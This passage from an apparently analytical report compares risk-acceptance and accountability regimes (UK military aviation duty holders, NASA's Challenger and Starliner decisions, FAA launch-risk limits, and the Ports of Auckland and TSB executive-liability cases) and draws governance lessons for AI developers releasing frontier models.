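The commander still has to show that the risk is ALARP. DE&S values each death prevented at £2 million, so removing the risk is worth 0.001 × £4 million, or £4,000 a year, and £80,000 over 20 years. DE&S then multiplies this by a disproportion factor, from 1 for the least serious class of risk to 10 for the most serious. The commander should pay for a precaution that costs less than £80,000 if the factor is 1, or less than £480,000 if it is 6. This puts numbers on the "gross disproportion" that the judges in *Edwards* left vague, although DE&S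 warns that such a calculation is not enough on its own to show that a risk is ALARP.

Now suppose that mechanics begin to find fuel leaks, and engineers expect a fatal fire about once in ten years. The risk becomes medium and goes up to the two-star operating duty holder. If a third crew member joins the flights, or if the wreck could kill someone on the ground, the severity becomes catastrophic and the risk rises to high, but the same officer still owns it. If engineers come to expect a fire every year, the risk is very high and only the head of the service may accept it. Each of these officers must also stop the flights if the risk is not tolerable and ALARP, because the matrix determines only who owns the risk. A senior officer usually has more money to spend on preventing a fire, although signing for the risk does not itself make one less likely.

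Where a risk could cause what the regulator calls societal concern, such as an accident with many deaths, no one below the head of the service may hold it, and the Defence Secretary should be told before the head of the service accepts it. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), a safety rule that covers all of defence and not only aircraft, requires commanders and managers to pass upwards any risk greater than they have authority to accept.

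Under the present matrix, a fire that could kill a whole Nimrod crew would be at least a medium risk, however unlikely. A two-star officer, the rank the MOD removed from above Baber, would have to own it. But the matrix would not have helped while H73 remained unclassified. A rule about who may accept a risk of a given size works only after someone competent has estimated the size, and the organisation that estimated the Nimrod's risks did it badly.

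The rules also require a record. The Military Aviation Authority's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)* (2024), a consultation draft of the risk rule, lists what each entry should contain, including the precautions that the duty holder rejected as grossly disproportionate and why. The Coal Board had no such record to show the court in *Edwards*. But the regulator accepts that only a court can decide definitively, after an accident, whether a risk was tolerable and ALARP.

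### When others overrule a duty holder

A duty holder may know what would make an aircraft safer but lack the money to buy it. Under the current rules, if a duty holder objects to a budget decision on safety grounds, the objection is recorded and stays visible in later planning rounds for as long as it stands. If the MOD overrules the objection, a named person of at least two-star rank or equivalent must take responsibility for that decision. The MOD still cannot make the duty holder accept the resulting risk. If the risk is not as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the flying stops, so a budget holder who rejects the request may lose the use of the aircraft.

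War is the main exception. Duty holders define an operating envelope for each aircraft, covering such things as its roles, crew training and approved tactics. A commander on operations may order an aircraft outside that envelope if the mission demands it. The commander then owns the added risk and must be ready to justify the order afterwards. A commander who plans this in advance should consult the duty holder, who can take a serious disagreement up to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Under the rules, 72 hours is the longest reasonable time to operate outside the envelope, except in the rarest circumstances.

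A company could copy this arrangement. Its chief executive would still be able to release a model over a safety officer's refusal, but would then be named as the person responsible for the risk. But the military arrangement depends on urgent needs being occasional and on someone higher up being able to judge whether they were real. A developer that is always racing a competitor could claim an urgent need at every release.

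### The American version

The US armed forces also use a risk's severity and probability to determine how senior the person accepting it must be. Their standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades risks as low, medium, serious or high, and separate Department of Defense instructions set out who may accept each grade. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, from September 2023, as the standard's current edition. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, quote the policy of the early 2010s, which required risks to be accepted before anyone was exposed to the hazard. A programme manager could accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer serious ones, and the service's head of acquisition high ones.

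These officials buy equipment that most of them will never fly in, so the standard gives a role to a user representative, who speaks for the operators and maintainers. According to the text reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, this representative takes part throughout the life of the system and must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Air Force slides in NDIA (2015) explain that this allows users to prevent the acceptance of a risk they find unacceptable. If accidents or feedback later show that a risk is greater or smaller than previously thought, someone with the right authority must accept it again.

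Britain gives the decision to an experienced flyer, while the American rule leaves it with the buyer and gives the flyers a veto over the larger risks. The American rule would probably have brought the Nimrod's crews into the discussion of H73 if someone had graded it as serious. Neither country gives the people under the flight path a similar veto. A user representative at an AI company would have the same limitation, because the customers who want a model are often not the people it could harm.

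### How well the British system has worked

Early reviews were favourable. The MAA External Audit Panel, which checked how the MOD had carried out Haddon-Cave's recommendations, found that duty holders understood the concept of risk to life and that it appeared to be embedded at their level, though the regulator still had work to do. Haddon-Cave praised the new regulator's speed in 2013, but the system was largely his own design.

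The regulator's own amendments reveal more about the difficulties. In June 2015 it changed the rule so that duty holders would answer more for safe operation than for airworthiness or maintenance. The Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015) explained that duty holders had "no authority over the standards" to which others carried out that work. Within two months the regulator restored the old text. The Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 15/31* (2015) explained that the regulator had made the change without proper consultation, but did not address the point about authority.

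The current rule partly answers it. Duty holders are still legally accountable for maintenance and continuing airworthiness, but their role is limited to oversight when an approved outside organisation does the maintenance. A separate official is personally accountable for the airworthiness of the design. Blame for an accident could therefore still fall on several people, but unlike in 2004, each person's share would be defined and agreed in advance.

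Duty holders also need someone to question them. The Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 20/11* (2020) warned that they might manage risks poorly without independent review, and described the role of the senior operator, an adviser who gives them independent oversight. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave complained that the MOD he investigated rewarded people for conforming rather than for asking awkward questions.

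Personal accountability may also make officers too cautious. A duty holder who lets an aircraft fly may have to explain a death in court, while one who grounds it risks only an argument with colleagues. Haddon-Cave wanted people in the system to be "risk sensible", neither cavalier about risk nor averse to it. The commander's power to exceed the envelope guards against excessive caution in wartime, but nobody has an equivalent power in peacetime training.

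### What the system depends on

The duty holder system relies on a chain of command. An officer who lacks the authority to accept a risk always has a superior who may have it, and for the gravest risks the chain reaches a minister who answers to Parliament. The matrix also relies on experience. Engineers can estimate that a failure is likely once in ten years because they have records of similar aircraft, and the operating envelope limits how crews will use the aircraft. Such records can still mislead easily. Nimrod XV230's long history of safe flying was the main reason nobody examined the duct closely. A frontier model has a history of only months, and its users keep finding new uses for it.

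Most of the people at risk are service personnel, who train for dangerous work under officers with a duty of care towards them. Duty holders owe that duty to the wider public too, and the matrix gives public deaths extra weight. Its highest category, catastrophic, starts at one public death or three military deaths. An accident that killed one villager would therefore get the same rating as an AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people. In the British system, only the rule on societal concern separates the two, by bringing in the Defence Secretary. A private developer that copied the matrix would need someone outside the company to take that role.

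## Spaceflight: crews consent to risk and the public gets a fixed limit

American spaceflight has different rules for the people aboard a rocket and the people on the ground. NASA must get formal consent on its astronauts' behalf before exposing them to a risk. On private launches, passengers consent for themselves, and the federal government limits the risk to everyone else. NASA rewrote its rules after losing two space shuttles. The night before the first was lost, a manager at a contractor signed the company's approval of the launch, although most of its engineers opposed it.

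### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the pair of rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The Utah company Morton Thiokol made the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the decision to launch from the testimony of those who took part.

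Contractors certified their hardware in writing, and approval then passed up through three levels of NASA management to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a flight in 1985 damaged them badly, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on later launches and then waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, knew about the constraint or the waivers. On 9 January, Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programmes, signed a certificate for Challenger's boosters that did not mention the O-rings.

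On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). In the coldest launch so far, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers had later found jet-black soot between them, which meant hot gas had got past the first ring. The engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold hardens the rubber, so it seals a gap about as well as a brick pushed into a crack. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

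The evidence for this was incomplete. Gas had also got past an O-ring during a launch at 75°F, and ground tests at temperatures as low as 36°F had shown no leak. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold launch was much worse. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's motor project and was at the launch site in Florida, objected that the test motors had spent only about six hours outside a heated building. But Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked.

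Mulloy thought that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he may have complained that NASA could not launch until April under such a rule. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster, asked for his view, said he could not recommend launching. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his team, and the discussion lasted thirty minutes.

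During the break Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said that the managers had to decide. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson tried again. Thompson sketched the joint, Boisjoly held up photographs of the soot, and both stopped when they realised nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal the joint if the first did not.

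At about 11 pm Kilminster read the new recommendation to NASA. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, assumed he would have to sign it and said he would not. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2021), NASA had asked the company for a letter of approval, which McDonald declined to sign. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request to McDonald and that Kilminster normally signed such papers. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it to Florida shortly before midnight. Newspapers later reported that McDonald's supervisor had overruled him, but McDonald told the Rogers Commission that this was wrong. He said he had chosen not to sign because he thought the recommendation should come from the engineers who understood the problem best.

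### Why the signature did not help

McDonald's refusal had no effect because somebody else could sign. No rule required anyone to report it, or to hold the countdown until a more senior person had considered it. McDonald then gave Mulloy and Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, three reasons to postpone: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and a storm that would keep ships from recovering the boosters. They told him these were not his problems, but they would pass his concerns on as advice. When they telephoned Aldrich, they discussed the ships and the ice but not the O-rings.

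Mulloy defended this by saying that nobody had broken a launch rule or needed a waiver, so the matter belonged at his level. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared it to arguing with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, and said he thought he would at least mention that to the pilot. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The officials with the authority to launch therefore accepted a risk that nobody had described to them.

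Kilminster's signature even helped to hide the dispute. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at 5 am that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it, and he saw the signed fax. When the Commission asked why he had not told Moore or Aldrich, he cited the fax. It gave the company's conclusion and some of its reasoning, but not the fact that the engineers still disagreed. Lucas said that he would have objected to the launch if he had known. He would have learned of the disagreement from the kind of record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for AI developers, which names the challengers as well as the person who decided.

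The burden of proof had also shifted. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had to convince a critical audience at Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that the seal would fail, since damaged seals had held on earlier flights, or that it would hold in such cold. When the evidence is this weak, whoever has the burden of proof loses, as the National Coal Board did in *Edwards*.

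Something similar happened the next morning with the ice. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that the launch was safe. NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal and went ahead. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and concluded that the ice did not cause the accident, but it criticised NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove a launch unsafe. An AI company could put its evaluators in the same position by fixing a release date and asking them to show that the model is dangerous.

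The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. The managers may well have believed their own argument, because the Commission also found that neither they nor their counterparts at Marshall had considered the erosion critical before the cold was forecast. If so, protecting them from commercial pressure would not have been enough without someone outside the project who could reject their reasoning.

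### NASA's present rule

NASA created such a role after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts in 2003. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that the accident investigators recommended an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and every waiver of them. NASA extended the idea to all its space flight programmes. A technical authority is an expert outside the project's chain of command who must agree before the project manager can accept a risk. NASA has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Under NASA's (2020) governance handbook, amended in 2023, they get their authority from the agency's head, the Administrator, and their funding from outside the programmes they oversee.

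NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) makes one individual, rather than a committee, accountable for each decision to accept a risk. That person signs a form giving the technical case, the assumptions behind it, the total risk from all sources where it can be estimated, and the reasons for accepting the risk. The technical authorities then sign the same form and record whether they agree that the case is sound, that the person accepting the risk has the authority to do so, and that the risk is acceptable.

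If a technical authority disagrees, it must take the decision one level up. If it agrees, the manager must still report the accepted risk one level up, so that someone can track how the risks accumulate. The rule covers waivers and readiness reviews as well as decisions explicitly labelled as risk acceptance. Someone must also periodically check whether the assumptions still hold.

Had these requirements applied before the Challenger launch, each of Mulloy's six waivers would have needed an independent signature, and the next level up would have been told about them. The dispute over the cold would have reached Aldrich whether or not the technical authority sided with the engineers. But independence does not guarantee better judgement. Hardy worked outside the booster project and gave an engineer's opinion, and he thought the engineers at Thiokol were wrong.

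Anyone at NASA can also file a formal dissent. The two sides must jointly write down which facts they agree on and where they differ, then present both positions to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal up to the Administrator. The handbook requires a "clear and sound rationale" rather than vague opposition. Engineers can seldom quantify a danger they have only just noticed. Boisjoly had a rationale but no number, so his dissent would have depended on managers not dismissing it for lack of one.

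A technical authority can object to a launch but does not have the final say. Its objection goes up the chain until somebody settles it, and the last person who can, the Administrator, answers to the President for NASA's schedule and budget as well as its safety. When the technical authority agrees that a risk is acceptable, it also agrees that the decision strikes the right balance between safety, mission success, cost and schedule.

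### Who consents for the crew and the public

When people will be at risk, NASA requires their official spokesperson and their supervisors to consent formally on their behalf. British military aviation has no such requirement. For a crewed flight, the project manager, the technical authorities and a representative of the astronauts must all agree. The American military gives its user representatives a similar role for serious and high risks, while NASA's requirement applies to any risk to people.

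An earlier version of NASA's safety policy, from 2008, required consent from "the actual risk taker" as well as from a supervisor. Its replacement (NASA, 2022) instead allows employees to refuse any work that would expose them to a risk of death or serious harm that they consider unacceptable. An astronaut can still say no but has to speak up to do so, which may be difficult for someone who has trained for years and hopes to fly again.

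Consent also depends on what people know. The Rogers Commission thought NASA should have told Challenger's crew about the ice, which covered their escape route from the launch pad. A spokesperson who had seen only Kilminster's fax could have consented to the launch without learning about the dispute over the O-rings.

The Administrator is the spokesperson for the general public. Under the 2022 safety policy, a mission that follows the applicable safety standards needs no separate consent. Otherwise, an authorised official has to agree to expose the public to harm, and the Administrator can delegate that power to other senior officials. The Administrator therefore both runs the missions and consents on behalf of bystanders. Because the President appoints the Administrator and the Senate confirms the appointment, the Administrator has a better claim to speak for the public than a company executive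 would, but the people near a launch site still have no representative of their own.

### Starliner

NASA had these rules in place when it launched two astronauts in Boeing's new Starliner capsule in June 2024. Michigan Public (2026) reports that several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, which made it harder to steer and dock. NASA and Boeing deliberated for months and then brought Starliner back without its crew. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, came home in a SpaceX capsule nine months after the launch.

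An investigation team finished its report in November 2025, and NASA released it the following February, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator after the flight, told reporters that Starliner had engineering faults but that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", as quoted in Scientific American. He held NASA responsible as well as Boeing. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space," he said, as quoted in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*.

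Isaacman also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, which includes the Challenger and Columbia disasters. He said NASA should have done this from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). The independent signatures had not removed the kind of pressure the Rogers Commission found 40 years earlier. As with the Nimrod's unclassified fire hazard, a careful procedure for serious risks does little good if the people under pressure can decide which risks are serious.

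NASA did better once the capsule was in orbit. Its officials again had uncertain evidence about a component that the crew's lives depended on, and this time they chose the cautious option. The rules may have helped, but circumstances also did, because the astronauts were safe on the space station and NASA could send another company's capsule for them. A signatory can refuse much more easily when refusing means delay and embarrassment but not the loss of the whole mission.

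### A number for the people underneath

When a private company launches a rocket, neither its managers nor its passengers can accept risk for the public. The company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates commercial launches. The FAA's current licensing rules, Part 450 of its regulations, date from 2020. As adopted, they set these limits for each launch:

| Who is at risk | Expected casualties in the whole group | Chance of death or serious injury for any one person |
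|---|---|---|
| The public | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Workers at neighbouring launch sites | 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) | 1 in 100,000 |
| People on board | No limit | No limit |

To work out the expected casualties, analysts list the ways the rocket could fail. They multiply the probability of each failure by the average number of people it would kill or seriously injure, and add up the results. Suppose a rocket has a one in 1,000 chance of failing over a small town, and the debris would cause an average of 0.05 casualties. This failure adds 0.00005 to the total, half of what the FAA allows for the public.

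The public needs both limits. If one person living near the launch path faced a one in 20,000 chance of injury, the launch could meet the group limit even though that person's risk was 50 times the individual limit. If a million people each faced a one in two million chance, everyone would be within the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties would be 0.5, or 5,000 times the group limit.

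However, an average doesn't distinguish a one in 10,000 chance of injuring one person from a one in 10 million chance of injuring 1,000, since both give an expected 0.0001 casualties. Part 450 therefore separately requires operators to guard against failures that would hurt many people, however unlikely. An operator can meet this requirement, for example, by fitting the rocket with a system that ends the flight before a stray rocket reaches a populated area.

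The limits also apply to each launch separately. If there were 200 launches a year and each just met the group limit, the public could expect 0.02 casualties a year, or one every 50 years. At 2,000 launches a year, the public could expect one every five years, although each launch would still be legal. The judges in *Edwards* similarly disagreed about whether to consider one mine road or all of them.

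All these figures depend on an estimate of how often the rocket will fail, and a new rocket has no flight record. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, Part 450 requires the estimate to account for how other new rockets from similarly experienced developers performed. New rockets fail often, so a company cannot assume its own will be an exception. The operator does the calculation, but the FAA reviews it before granting a licence.

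### What passengers can agree to

The people on board are protected mainly by informed consent rather than a fixed limit. Before a passenger pays or agrees to fly, the company must explain the risks in writing, including the vehicle's safety record, and state that the government has not certified it as safe for passengers. The passenger can ask questions before signing a consent form. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from making most rules to protect people on board, so that the young industry could experiment, and it has extended the bar several times.

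A passenger's consent covers only that passenger, so it does not allow the company to fly a more dangerous route over a town, even if everyone on board is willing. The company may expose the people in the town to a risk below the limit without asking them. Neither its chief executive nor its passengers can raise that limit, whatever the company offers the townspeople and however valuable the flight would be.

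Only the government can do that. The law allows a waiver for an individual applicant if it is in the public interest and does not jeopardise public safety, property or national security. The Secretary of Transportation has delegated this power to the FAA, which has occasionally granted waivers of its risk limits. Part 450 lets companies use equally safe alternatives to many of its detailed requirements, but as adopted it did not allow alternatives to the risk limits.

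In December 2020, SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket in Texas after the FAA refused its request for a waiver to exceed the limit on public risk. The prototype exploded on landing, but no one was hurt. The FAA said the following February that it had required the company to investigate the violation and to review its safety culture and how it made decisions. The FAA clearly had the authority to decide whether to accept the extra risk, but a licensing rule does not physically stop a launch. A regulator that responds only afterwards depends on the company's willingness to obey.

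### Who pays if the rocket hits something

A launch within the limits can still injure people, so the law also requires the company to be able to compensate them. The FAA estimates the maximum probable loss, which claims by outsiders should have no more than about a one in 10 million chance of exceeding. The company must have insurance or enough money to cover that loss, up to $500 million or the most insurance it can buy at a reasonable price, whichever is less.

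Under a scheme that Congress created in 1988 and has renewed many times, the government would pay claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation since 1989, if Congress voted the money. The company would again be liable for anything above that limit, and the scheme doesn't cover losses from the company's wilful misconduct. Passengers must waive their claims against the federal government, but people on the ground don't have to waive any claims.

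Taxpayers therefore carry part of the largest risks, because Congress wanted to encourage the industry. Critics can fairly call this a subsidy, and it may weaken a company's reason to prevent the worst accidents. The fixed limit on public risk partly makes up for this, because the company has to meet it however good its insurance is. The scheme also relies on someone being able to estimate a plausible worst loss. The FAA can do this before a launch because a rocket carries a known amount of fuel and its debris can fall only so far. An insurer has no comparable way to put an upper limit on the damage that people might do with a frontier model.

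## Two executives held personally responsible: Ports of Auckland and TSB

When a private company leaves a danger in place and someone is harmed, courts and regulators usually punish the company. In two recent cases they also punished an executive. A New Zealand court convicted the former chief executive of Auckland's port after a container crushed a worker. A British regulator fined the chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank, after a computer migration locked customers out of their accounts. Both men had relied on other people's work without checking it well enough, though neither acted dishonestly.

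### A death on the night shift

Early on 30 August 2020, Pala'amo Kalati, aged 31, was working as a lasher, a stevedore who fastens containers to a ship's deck and to each other. The port prohibited anyone from coming within three container widths, about seven metres, of a working crane. *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (Gault, 2026) recounts that Kalati and a colleague asked their foreman whether they should refasten some containers. The foreman agreed, despite knowing that a crane was unloading the next bays. The crane operator could not see the two lashers. He lifted two containers that were still locked at one point to a third below them. The third container broke loose and killed Kalati.

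The port company pleaded guilty to safety offences. The regulator, Maritime New Zealand, also prosecuted Tony Gibson, its chief executive from 2011 to 2021. A judge convicted Gibson in November 2024 after a seven-week trial, and in February 2025 fined him NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 in costs. Justice Gault of the High Court dismissed his appeal against conviction and sentence in March 2026. Gibson was the first officer of a large New Zealand company to be found guilty of this offence, according to Maritime New Zealand's *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025).

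### What a chief executive must know and do

New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 gives companies much the same duty as British law does. It also places a separate duty on their officers, meaning directors and anyone else with significant influence over management. An officer must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its duty, with the care and skill of a reasonable officer in the same position. This includes taking reasonable steps to:

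- keep their knowledge of health and safety up to date;
- understand the company's operations and the hazards they involve;
- ensure that the company has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to control risks;
- ensure that it has processes for receiving information about incidents and hazards and responding in time;
- ensure that it has processes for meeting its legal duties;
- verify that the company really provides and uses all of these resources and processes.

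The charge against Gibson concerned the third and last items. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had not taken reasonable steps, whereas in *Edwards* the burden of proof was on the National Coal Board. But the prosecution did not have to show that he meant to break the law or knew he was doing so. The company's guilt did not prove his, because a company can break the law even if its chief executive did everything anyone could reasonably expect.

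Justice Gault accepted that the head of a company with about 650 employees cannot know every operating rule or watch every worker, but a chief executive must find out whether the controls on the most serious risks work in practice. At the port, the training materials described the three-container rule inconsistently, and lashers on the night shift often broke it. Gibson did not know this, but the court held that he should have made sure the company measured whether people followed the rule.

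Gibson had received several warnings. After another worker died in 2018, he was on notice that the company struggled to monitor what its staff actually did. According to a report to the board in March 2019, its table of incidents was probably incomplete because staff were not reporting them all. The stevedores' manager twice proposed putting them into crews, each with a coach to observe their work, and the company refused both times. More senior managers rejected the first proposal without telling Gibson, but the trial judge concluded that he must have known about the second. Physical controls that needed no new technology were also available, and the company introduced them quickly after Kalati's death.

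### Why delegation was not enough

Gibson had ten full-time safety staff, outside auditors and a database of safety observations, and his lawyers argued that he was entitled to rely on them. Justice Gault agreed that an officer may rely on subordinates and experts where that is reasonable. But Gibson could not know that the lashers obeyed a rule just because the rule existed and a team ran it. Even if someone had assured him that they did, he could have relied on the assurance only if it had a proper basis.

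He ran 30 workshops a year with staff, never restricted spending on safety, and introduced platforms so that lashers no longer had to remove locks from containers hanging over the wharf. Justice Gault thought the prosecution had understated his good record, but held that reasonable conduct in most areas does not excuse an unreasonable omission in another.

Executives can fairly complain that this standard is hard to predict. Defence witnesses said that Gibson was doing as much as anyone in a similar post in New Zealand, and the prosecution brought no evidence of what other ports did. Justice Gault held that common practice is relevant but not decisive, much as Lord Reid had in the window cleaner's case. The prosecution's own expert seemed to accept that the accident might not have happened six months later, because the port's system was improving. An Australian court had acquitted another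 executive, Mr Doble, who relied on his safety adviser. Gault treated the two outcomes as consistent because each depended on its facts, which leaves other executives unsure how much checking is enough.

The trial judge acquitted Gibson of one allegation. During the pandemic the company had removed the supervisors who directed the lashers, and the prosecution said he should have ensured a proper replacement. The judge was not sure that a reasonable chief executive would have done more. So the death did not by itself make Gibson guilty of every failing that might have contributed to it.

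### The British and New Zealand tests

Under section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, by contrast, the prosecutor must first prove that the company committed an offence, and then that a director, manager or similar officer consented to it, connived at it or caused it through neglect. Consent means knowing about the offence and agreeing to it, while connivance means knowing about it and ignoring it. Neglect does not require knowledge. In *R v P* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that it can be enough if the circumstances should have prompted the officer to check.

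New Zealand used to have a test closer to consent and connivance. The law punished officers who had directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in the company's failure. Officers who asked no questions were harder to hold liable, because they knew of little to assent to. After an explosion killed 29 men at the Pike River coal mine in 2010, a royal commission judged the test inadequate for making the people in charge maintain a safety system.

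Gibson's warnings might have made him guilty of neglect in Britain too. New Zealand's law requires officers to look for problems, so the difference between the two laws would matter more for an executive who had received no warnings. The British penalty can be harsher, since many offences carry up to two years in prison, while Gibson's offence carries only a fine of up to NZ$300,000. An AI developer's chief executive could more easily avoid liability under Britain's section 37 than under New Zealand's law by not looking at the test results, although doing so deliberately might itself amount to connivance or neglect.

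New Zealand has since narrowed its rule on officers' duties. Bell Gully's *Refocusing health and safety* records calls after the Gibson case for clearer limits on those duties. An amending Act became law in July 2026 and takes effect in April 2027. Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law* explains that due diligence will then cover an officer's governance role but not a separate operational role in the same company. Justice Gault had found no meaningful distinction between the two roles for someone like Gibson. According to WorkSafe's *Understanding the changes to health and safety law*, officers will still have to verify that the company uses its safety processes, so the amendment keeps one of the duties Gibson breached. The opposition Labour Party promised to repeal the Act if it won the November 2026 election.

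### How TSB decided it was ready

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers. Banco de Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bid for TSB the next year, partly to save money by moving it onto Sabadell's system. TSB hired a Sabadell subsidiary, SABIS, to build and run the new platform. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, with whom TSB had no direct contracts for this work. Carlos Abarca, who had run SABIS in Spain, became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015, so he was responsible for judging whether a business he used to lead was ready.

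The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, reconstructed the decision in its *Final Notice* (2023), which describes repeated delays. TSB missed its first date, in November 2017, and announced a new period for the migration almost a month before finishing the new plan. In January 2018, the bank's risk staff warned that an April migration would mean departing from three of the principles meant to make it safe. Services that TSB had moved early, including its mobile app and cash machines, had already suffered faults. Even so, TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

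In the last weeks, assurances passed up a chain:

| April 2018 | Who gave the assurance | Who received it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–10 | Four critical suppliers | SABIS | Their own readiness |
| 5 | SABIS | Abarca | Its expectation of being ready, with some tests unfinished and one supplier yet to confirm |
| 17 | Abarca | TSB's board | SABIS's readiness, and his view that its confirmation was reliable |

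All but one of the statements from SABIS and the suppliers came with caveats about unfinished tests or tasks. SABIS completed its remaining tests by 17 April, but Abarca did not ask it for an updated confirmation or check whether it had critically assessed what its suppliers said. He wrote to the board, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

On 18 April the board received a 972-page memorandum that recommended going ahead. It included signed statements from the heads of each business area and opinions from the bank's risk and audit staff. The PRA noted that the executives' statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. The SABIS letter was in a data room with the other evidence, but the board papers included Abarca's conclusion without the letter it relied on. Kilminster's fax before the Challenger launch had a similar omission.

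The board delegated the final approval to a sub-committee, which could authorise an executive team to start. TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but online banking, telephone banking and branch technology failed. Going back to Lloyds's system was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

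### How the Senior Managers Regime identified him

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, following the banking commission's proposals. A bank must get a regulator's approval before someone takes a senior management role. The regulator considers whether the person is honest, competent and financially sound. Its approval does not cover the person's later decisions, so Abarca's appointment did not mean the regulator had endorsed the migration.

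Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities. Abarca's covered the design and management of the migration, and TSB had made him responsible for its relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. He shared some outsourcing duties with another senior manager, but the division was in writing. This made it much easier to identify who was responsible for SABIS than it had been for the Nimrod.

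The person identified as responsible is at fault only if they failed to take reasonable steps, as in the 2013 plan. A law passed that year would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament changed this in 2016 and left the burden of proof with the regulator. In Abarca's case, the PRA concluded that he had not properly supervised SABIS or obtained enough assurance from it. His conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. Under that wording, a manager could make a reasonable decision that turns out badly and not be at fault.

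### Who was punished and who was not

Gibson's supporters felt that the regulator had singled him out. The port's board had ultimate oversight of safety and had set some of the priorities he followed, but Maritime New Zealand charged neither the directors nor the other senior managers. The managers who first rejected the proposal to reorganise the crews did not give evidence. Justice Gault treated their conduct as background, because his task was to decide whether Gibson had met his own duty. That reasoning is sound in a criminal trial, but it does not explain why Gibson was the only person on trial.

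At TSB, Abarca is the only individual regulators are known to have fined over the migration. Slaughter and May, the law firm that TSB's board asked to investigate, found in 2019 that the directors had not challenged the revised timetable enough. The chief executive, Paul Pester, had left in September 2018. Fining Abarca was not arbitrary, because he was closest to the oversight failure the regulator identified. But the board had accepted a thin assurance about the bank's most important supplier after its own risk officer warned that the bank did not understand its exposure.

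Both companies were also punished, which weakens the scapegoat objection. In sentencing the port company, the court started from a fine of NZ$850,000, compared with NZ$140,000 for Gibson. The Bank of England reported that the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, jointly fined TSB £48.65 million. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

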